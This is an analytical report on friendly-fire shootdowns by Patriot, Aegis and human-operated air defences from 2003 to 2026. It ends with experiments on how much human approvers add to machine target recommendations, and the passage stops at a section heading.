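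Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and because it did not answer identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

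A reply in mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the launch. The Tornado's transponder had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew the transponder had failed. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

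The crew had no other good source of information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought more information about the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The British board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal described these operators as newly trained, and reported that the battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. The board considered them fully trained, but said their training had covered generic threats, with too little on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false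 alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed its rules, and it blamed the aircraft's failed transponder for the misidentification, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of contributory factors also includes those rules, the computer's criteria, the crew's training and the planning of the flight route. The longer list is more useful because transponders will always fail occasionally, and a safe system has to cope when one does.

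### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The F-16 incident took place about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported, citing Central Command, that a Patriot radar had locked on to the aircraft and the pilot had responded with an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. No American was hurt. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one, so the false alarm that led to a shot was the pilot's. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but it remains unclear how its computer had classified the F-16.

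StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is right, nobody was at the controls to question a label or stop a launch. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention this, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

The incident also gives some idea of what the crew that shot down the Tornado would have risked by waiting. A real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery and disabled a radar but killed no one. This may have been luck, particularly if the crew was under cover, and a battery without its radar cannot protect anyone from ballistic missiles. Still, the incident supports the military analyst Larry Lewis's argument, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, that forces should sometimes accept more danger to their machines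 to gain time to identify a target.

By then many pilots feared Patriot. Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in the National Interest's *Fact*, describes aircrews dropping chaff (strips that confuse radar), swerving, and asking radar control planes to get a battery to break its lock. In his last e-mail home, White listed avoiding Patriots among his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

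*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of White's death. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and after the war he led an Army study of how Patriot crews had performed. He writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

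On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The standby rule had added a human decision before launch, which fell to the tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters. He ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning them only to prepare, and did not realise that he was ordering a launch. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. On its final approach, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own radar seeker, found none, and hit White's F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

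In a 2019 paper for CNA, a research organisation, Lewis wrote that Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved without independently checking the information he had. In Hawley's account, nobody knowingly approved the shot. Both men were well placed to know, and Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot's performance in the war. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft as a missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Its published summary gave no details of the violations, so it does not settle which account is right.

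Hawley attributes the false missile track, which two batteries reported, to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first.

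A Patriot interceptor can be stopped in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping this one. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and relied on hindsight. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported the decision when Central Command released its findings, more than 20 months after the shooting.

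### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job, defending against ballistic missiles, well. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

Published engagement totals differ because authors count different things. The board counts the nine missiles and treats friendly fire separately. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley adds the two aircraft and gets 11 engagements, 18% of them friendly. *Machine Failing* also includes the F-16, for a total of 12, 25% of them friendly. Patriot never fired at the F-16, so 11 is the better total for judging its launches.

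Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days. That is more than 4,500 for every missile attack, which the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to one. Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. The error rate per observation was much lower, because about 60 American and allied batteries were operating. If each had tracked every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake.

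Two of the 11 targets Patriot fired at were friendly, because harmless aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The Army had prepared for a war with many more missiles. The board judged that a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted its software, would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war.

### Automatic in practice

Patriot can fire in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Hawley argues that the difference can disappear in practice, because an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

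Hawley reasons that to veto the computer's choice, an operator has to be alert when the false track appears, have information the computer lacks, and understand the software well enough to recognise a situation it handles badly. All this has to happen within the time available, which for the Tornado was a minute. An operator who lacks any of these will usually let the computer's choice stand. Michael Vane, the general who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

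Hawley thought the Army had made this worse. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and in a nuclear war a false alarm would have been a small concern. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft. When it entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army became confident in it, though the number of Scuds Patriot stopped is disputed. Over the next decade, the Army gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

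The Tornado case fits this explanation well. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, not the computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also reports that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley's team called this automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory. White's death fits the explanation less well. By Hawley's own account, the tactical director either did not know or forgot what his order would do, rather than deferring to the computer's judgement. Better training might have prevented that, but so might a control that did not turn an order to get ready into an order to fire.

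*Machine Failing* places the blame earlier, on how the Army bought the software. It objects to explanations based on crews mainly because even experienced operators would have had very little time and information with which to overrule the system. Hawley accepts much of this. He traces the crews' mistakes to choices that designers, testers and commanders made years earlier, and admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who mostly watches a machine. If no realistic amount of training is enough, the problem affects good crews as well as poor ones.

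The British findings suggest that training could still have helped prevent the loss of the Tornado. A Patriot crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited for the flight path to change. Waiting would have meant some risk of losing the radar to a real missile. Commanders should decide whether to accept that risk before the battle, rather than leave the decision to an operator who has less than a minute.

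### The same automation on Navy ships

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same as Patriot, including firing by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation's habits shape its crews' trust in a machine. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics of the training said it emphasised rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to get as many air units as possible on the contact.

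The Navy's Aegis differs from the Army's Patriot in design as well as culture. Aegis crews can separately switch on sets of automated rules for sending IFF queries within a chosen area, assigning identities, removing clutter from the screen, and firing. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence it. Some of what looks like a healthier attitude in the Navy may therefore come from better controls.

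The Navy's scepticism also had limits. Under the same manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF reply. By that rule, they would have treated the Tornado as an enemy. The ship that shot down Iran Air 655, the Vincennes, was an Aegis cruiser.

One shooting by Aegis and two by Patriot are too few to judge which approach is safer, because nobody has published how many harmless aircraft each system examined. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a display that was wrong, while the crew of the Vincennes misreported data that were correct. Teaching operators to doubt the machine could prevent the first kind of mistake but would do little about the second.

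### What the Army knew before the war

The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of mode 4 IFF was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises. The board was still puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to *Machine Failing*, which cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, operational tests had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operator training.

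Hawley had given a more general warning in 1992. After hearing reports of near misses in the first Gulf War, he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and urged caution about automatic mode, without success. After the 2003 shootings he gave the paper to the officer leading the Army's inquiry. One of the investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

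*Machine Failing* gives the fullest explanation of why such warnings did not lead to changes. The Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, used a "waterfall" process. They fixed the requirements first, then designed and built the system, and left most testing with soldiers until near the end, when basic changes were slow and expensive. Government auditors had noticed a similar pattern in 1983, when the Army went ahead with production even though tests had found major problems.

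This explains the broad missile criteria better than it explains the training. Telling crews that a descending aircraft could look like an anti-radiation missile would have needed no new software. Hawley's account, that the Army overrated its system after 1991, explains the training more convincingly. The IFF fault may have had a third cause. It involved equipment on aircraft as well as on the ground, and the board described identification as a problem that went beyond Patriot, so the office responsible for Patriot could not have fixed it alone.

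### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every launch now needed specific approval from the Air Force controlling authority. The people managing the flights could check independently whether one of them matched the track. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to request approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came, so there was no test of how many threats the rule would have caused it to miss. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

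The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents a launch until an operator explicitly consents to engaging that track. It replaces the improvised use of standby. By 2020 the Army's manual had also changed to allow crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews could still choose automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically did, according to Brookings. The computer had reported both aircraft lost in 2003 as missiles of these types, so the manual-only rule would not have covered them.

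Britain worked on the transponders. The commander who reviewed the board's report recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The table compares how these measures might have affected the two shootings.

| Measure | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force approval for each shot | Probably saved, if the call got through in time | Possibly saved, if there was time to check |
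| Weapon Safe | Not saved, because the crew chose to fire | Probably saved on Hawley's account, but not on Lewis's |
| Manual mode for aircraft | Not saved, because the label said "missile" | Not saved, for the same reason |
| Cockpit warning of IFF failure | Probably saved, because the crew could have followed the no-IFF procedure | No effect, because the false track came from interference |

Requiring approval from outside the battery is the only measure in the table that might have saved both aircraft, but it is also the most likely to let a real missile through.

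Training improved less than equipment did. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also ran a demonstration course where experts coached crews from an operational unit through repeated, demanding practice, and he reports good results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. The Army also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became expert.

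Most of the evidence on whether all this worked comes from tests, and it is discouraging. Hawley's 2011 article quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, who concluded from a recent trial that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not practised. He gave no figures, so such incidents may have become rarer.

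## Friendly fire with a person deciding, 2024 to 2026

In the Patriot shootings of 2003, the computer gave false reports. Three more recent cases help show whether people decide better without such a prompt. An American cruiser shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters over Kuwait, and an American aircraft apparently brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. All nine people aboard the five aircraft survived. The Navy has published a long investigation of the first case, but most public information about the other two comes from short statements and unnamed officials.

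### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in operations against the Houthis. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier group. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the cruiser's Aegis system as one of the most modern in service.

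On 21 December 2024 the Truman launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, commander of the Gettysburg, was surprised enough to call his superiors about the change. Air Force Times (2025), drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the air wing's plan for defending the group had not reached every unit involved.

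Late that evening, several friendly aircraft were still flying back to the carrier, including a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker, but observers on the Gettysburg believed they had all landed. The tanker and another jet were labelled "unknown" on the cruiser. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT, the Gettysburg's crew mistook the tanker for a cruise missile and fired at it. The tanker's two aviators watched the interceptor climb and assumed it was after a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit.

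About a minute later the Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet, which had just refuelled from the first. The pilot tried to outrun the missile on afterburner, and it passed about 100 feet away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew saw the missile's motor burn out. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the missile "deactivated", so it is unclear whether someone on the ship stopped it. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

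### What the captain and his crew knew

IFF should have shown that the jets were American, but the Gettysburg's equipment had been failing intermittently during the deployment. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found that the system sometimes displayed old replies, left out replies in mode 5 (the newer encrypted form of IFF), or failed to match replies with the radar picture that the ships shared. A jet could therefore have answered correctly without the crew seeing its reply. The sailors on duty did not know that the system was not working that night. In the 2003 Tornado shootdown, by contrast, the aircraft's own transponder had probably failed.

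The second source of identification was Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions. It had worked poorly for weeks and failed that evening from about six until just after nine. It was back more than two hours before the shots, but investigators still found a problem with the position reports. They also found that the crew had a "false belief" that both Link 16 and IFF were working properly. If the crew had known about the faults, they would have had reason to distrust the "unknown" label.

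The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble. Detecting a target late leaves less time to check it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cruise missile approaches at 250 metres a second, the ship wants to destroy it at least 10 kilometres away, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach that distance. The captain has 70 seconds to decide if radar detects the missile at 30 kilometres, but only 10 seconds if radar detects it at 15.

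The Navy did not accept the equipment faults as a full excuse. Task & Purpose quotes its finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Washington Times noted that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Investigators wrote that the captain had lost his grasp of the situation and that the team around him could not help him regain it. A Business Insider account, reposted as RecentlyHeard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*, adds that the crew may have been tired and that there was some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended.

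### The people who could have stopped the shots

The carrier group's staff could cancel an engagement, which provided a second human check above the captain. At 11:25 the staff's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire. He had about a minute to prevent the second launch. TWZ also reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

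U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, insistently if necessary, when a superior seems to be making a mistake. The finding complicates Kahn and colleagues' favourable comparison of Aegis crews with Patriot crews. Having several sailors help to identify each track, and encouraging them to object, adds little protection if they all believe that the jets have landed and that IFF works, because then nobody has a reason to object.

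The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. It had rejoined the group a few days earlier and took no part in planning the strikes. One official on the group's staff told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days, because the units never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. Crews that had rehearsed the jets' return might have spotted the missing IFF replies, or asked the carrier how many aircraft were still in the air.

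People often want a human to make the decision so that somebody can answer for it. In this case the public cannot tell how anyone was held accountable. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, but The Washington Times noted that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether he was removed for cause. Officials confirmed taking "accountability actions" but withheld the details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

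The Navy was more open about the equipment. It had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems by December 2025, and it started 15 training initiatives. Officials also told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. A second ship checking the Gettysburg's track might therefore have had the same fault.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Fifteen months later, just after seven in the morning on 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. It was the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said they happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Air defences can include fighters as well as ground batteries, and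 the statement did not specify which had fired.

Officials have added little since. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ruled out enemy fire. Kuwait acknowledged the incident and opened its own investigation, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*. In September, Valduga (*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted these three jets among four F-15Es lost in the campaign. Public information still did not fully explain why anyone had mistaken the three for enemies.

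Press reports are more specific. On 3 March, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, and that a missile from the ground was no longer the leading theory. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In June CBS News also referred to a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Elbalad News' *من سماء الكويت إلى عمق إيران*.

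These reports agree, but their unnamed sources may all have relied on the same preliminary finding. Physical evidence gives the reports some further support. A video appears to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both tail fins missing. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six aviators suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. A fighter is therefore the most likely explanation, though the evidence that only one was involved is weaker.

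Iranian accounts have changed. Iran's armed forces first claimed to have hit an American aircraft that crashed in Kuwait, but Caine's statement contradicts this. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three masked men who said they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two old F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet. They claimed that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports the interview as a claim and calls the single-F/A-18 story uncorroborated. CENTCOM mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, so such a raid is plausible. But the men placed it on the second day of the war, and the F-15Es went down on the third. Either somebody has mixed up the dates, perhaps because of the time difference with Washington, or the Kuwaitis were still confused the next day.

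If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, he could have flown closer to look first, which the Gettysburg's captain could not do. The former pilot said the usual procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes back, identify the aircraft by sight. He thought it would be hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. It is not clear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on, or what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or asked.

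If one fighter fired missiles at three friendly jets, its pilot would probably have formed one false belief and applied it to all three, rather than making three separate mistakes. If a pilot wrongly judged one friendly aircraft in a thousand to be hostile, and each judgement were independent, he would get three in a row wrong only once in a billion times. A person who approves each shot in turn may therefore provide only one independent check.

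The Kuwaitis also had recent evidence of the harm a missed threat could do. On 1 March, about a day before the friendly fire, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports that a US Army investigation later found that the jet-powered drone had evaded the defences.

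### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, where American forces were blockading Iranian ports and guiding merchant ships. The pilot ejected, and a drone boat picked him up. Nobody outside the military knew at first whether anything had hit the aircraft. Reuters' *US F-16 pilot in good condition after fighter downed near Iran* (2026) quotes President Trump as suggesting that the plane had either been hit or developed a fault.

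Two days later CENTCOM released a preliminary assessment that attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after friendly fire by another U.S. aircraft* (2026). CENTCOM has not described the sequence of events or confirmed that a missile struck the aircraft, and its full investigation was still under way as of 7 December.

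*F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident* (Pavithran, 2026) sets out three incompatible accounts from Iran. The semi-official Mehr news agency reported that Iranian air defences had shot the jet down, then withdrew the report. The armed forces' central headquarters then said, citing air-defence data, that another American F-16 had hit the jet by mistake. After CENTCOM published its assessment, a Revolutionary Guards spokesman called it false and claimed the Americans had destroyed their own jet deliberately. The second account came before the American one and broadly matches it. Iran has offered no public evidence for the third.

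According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Pentagon ujawnił przyczyny katastrofy F-16*, the New York Times reported that the leading hypothesis was that the F-16 was hit accidentally during an attempt to intercept an Iranian missile. If so, the pilot who fired may have aimed at the Iranian missile but hit the F-16 instead, much as a Patriot interceptor went to the wrong target when it hit Nathan White's F/A-18. Or the pilot may have mistaken the F-16 for the Iranian missile. Better identification before firing would help in the second case but might not in the first.

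On the day of CENTCOM's assessment, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Parnell wrote that there was nothing friendly about it, and Arab News' *US Defense Department replaces ‘friendly fire’ with ‘incorrect targeting’* reports that he had consulted President Trump. The new term covers attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces, so it excludes attacks on airliners, though these are also incorrect targeting in the ordinary sense. It also implies that somebody chose the wrong target, which may not have happened with the F-16.

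### Why three cases cannot settle the question of automation

| | Gettysburg | Kuwait | Strait of Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fired | The cruiser, on its captain's decision | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly one fighter pilot | Another US aircraft, on a preliminary assessment |
| Recent attack | Houthi drones and cruise missiles | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Iranian drones and missiles |
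| What the shooter thought the aircraft was | An anti-ship cruise missile | Not public | Not public |
| Public findings | Full investigation, partly redacted | None on the cause | Preliminary assessment only |

All three shootings came during or soon after real attacks, in airspace that friendly aircraft shared with drones or missiles. Time was probably short, although there are no published figures for how long the captain or either pilot had to decide. The Gettysburg case alone shows that a human decision does not reliably prevent false positives, though it does not show that a machine would have done better.

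An automatic mode on the Gettysburg would have received the same faulty IFF data. If its rules allowed it to fire at any unidentified object approaching the carrier, it might have fired at all three jets, while the crew held fire on one. But software could also have warned the crew that IFF had stopped working, or ignored missing replies while it was down. Over Kuwait, a lock that stopped the fighter from firing at aircraft giving a friendly IFF reply could have saved the F-15Es, if their transponders were on and the Kuwaiti jet could read the codes. Near Hormuz, automating the launch decision would make little difference if the missile changed targets in flight.

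A fair comparison would also need the decisions that went right. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and by 3 March 2026 American aircraft had carried out 2,000 strikes in the war with Iran. Those figures give some sense of scale, but they do not include the number of friendly aircraft that crews examined and left alone. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much that missing count matters.

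| | Friendly aircraft examined | Fired on by mistake | Real attackers | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews deciding | 50,000 | 5 (1 in 10,000) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Automatic mode | 2,000 | 1 (1 in 2,000) | 100 | 1 (1%) |

Here the crews cause five friendly-fire incidents and the automatic mode causes one, but the crews are five times less likely to fire on any one friendly aircraft. They also miss a larger share of the real attackers. Even these rates would be misleading if commanders used the automatic mode only when few friendly aircraft were flying, because it would then have operated in easier conditions.

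Near misses also matter, partly because so few shootings occur. On the night of 21 December the Gettysburg targeted three friendly jets, fired at two of them and hit one, so its number of mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. FlightGlobal's initial report, based on what CENTCOM had confirmed, mentioned only the jet that was hit. The Navy published its account of the other two almost a year later, after an investigation that it opened because it had lost an aircraft. If a crew targets a friendly jet but holds fire, and no aircraft is lost that night, there may be no public record of the mistake.

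## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

Unlike combat records, experiments can show how often people stop a machine's mistakes, because the researchers know the right answer for every target. The participants in the studies below were students, members of the public and cadets rather than missile crews. Participants who could identify targets well on their own were generally less easily swayed by a machine.

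### How much an approver adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure a person's contribution. They ask how much doubt remains about whether the system will fire once you know what the machine recommended. If there is none, the person is only repeating the machine's choice. If the recommendation tells you nothing about the outcome, the person alone decides it. The score is:

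responsibility = uncertainty about the outcome, given the machine's recommendation ÷ uncertainty about the outcome without it

Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, measured in bits. For an event with probability *p*, it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is one bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1. It measures influence, not blame or good judgement, so someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1.

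In Douer and Meyer's numerical example, 20% of the objects are real targets, and a mistake about a harmless object counts as two-thirds as bad as a mistake about a target. The person and the machine use different properties, such as appearance and radio emissions, so their errors are unrelated. The "sensitivity" of each is the gap, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and for harmless objects. The person knows how good the machine is and makes the best possible use of both sources.

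Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2, the person has a sensitivity of 1, and 200 out of 1,000 objects are targets. According to the formulas, the machine flags 139 of the targets and 54 harmless objects. The person approves 134 of those targets and 44 of those harmless objects, and so stops only about a fifth of the false alarms. Even a careful person would approve most of the false alarms, because an object that the machine has flagged has a 72% chance of being a target, and the person's own weaker evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh that.

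The person in the model may also fire at objects the machine did not recommend, which adds about seven shots. The system then fires at 185 objects in 1,000, so the uncertainty about whether it fires at a given object is 0.69 bits. Knowing the machine's recommendation reduces this to 0.135 bits. The person therefore accounts for about a fifth of the outcome (0.135 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.2). The next table keeps the same machine and changes the person.

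| Person's sensitivity | Right answers alone, on an even mix | Responsibility | False alarms approved, of 54 | Targets approved, of 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 20% | 44 | 134 |
| 2 | 84% | 55% | 20 | 132 |
| 3 | 93% | 64% | 8 | 135 |

A second checker needs independent information, and the first row shows that the information must also be good. More generally, Douer and Meyer found that the score falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and almost to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive.

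The score also depends on how the person and the machine's designers weigh false alarms against missed attacks. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the score was under 10% when both weighed them the same way. It rose to between 40% and 50% when the person's threshold for firing was more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. A government could therefore give an approver more influence by telling them to weigh false alarms much more heavily than the designers did, but the approver would then also refuse to fire at more real attacks.

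Douer and Meyer give the same score to a person who must approve each shot and to one who may only veto it, because both have the same information and face the same choice. But their model leaves out time, and approval and veto differ mainly in what happens when nobody answers. Suppose the person with a sensitivity of 1 has no time to respond to half of the machine's alerts. If the system needs approval, it doesn't fire on those alerts, and in total it fires at 22 of the flagged harmless objects and only 67 of the targets. If the person only has a veto, the system fires on every unanswered alert, and in total it fires at 49 harmless objects and 137 targets.

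The model assumes that people are perfectly rational, which real operators are not. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments in which people classified objects with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predicted scores correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how much they thought they did. The exception was people who were bad at the task but had a much better system to help them. They trusted the system too little, and their extra influence made the results worse.

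### A robot that disagreed at random

Other experiments have found that people trusted a machine too much. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

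The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, when it could not process them. It agreed with the participant in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whatever the right answer was. Participants did not find out during the task whether they had been right.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
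| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online group did worse than chance. The decision to fire followed the same pattern, with people changing their decision in 62% and 67% of disagreements. People who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed it (about 50). Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and giving it a human shape and manner made very little difference. People who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more often.

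Participants were less willing to change their answer when they had first said "civilian" than when they had first said "enemy". In a false positive, the machine reports an enemy where the person may see a civilian, so people probably resisted these errors somewhat better than the averages suggest.

Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, and argue that people might have noticed that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty. But the participants were only about 55% confident in their own first answers, so they could just as easily have taken frequent disagreement as a sign that the robot was the better judge. The experiment shows that people will defer to a machine in a simulated decision to kill without any evidence that it is reliable. Because there was no human adviser, it cannot show whether they would defer less to a human.

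### Nine countries and one military academy

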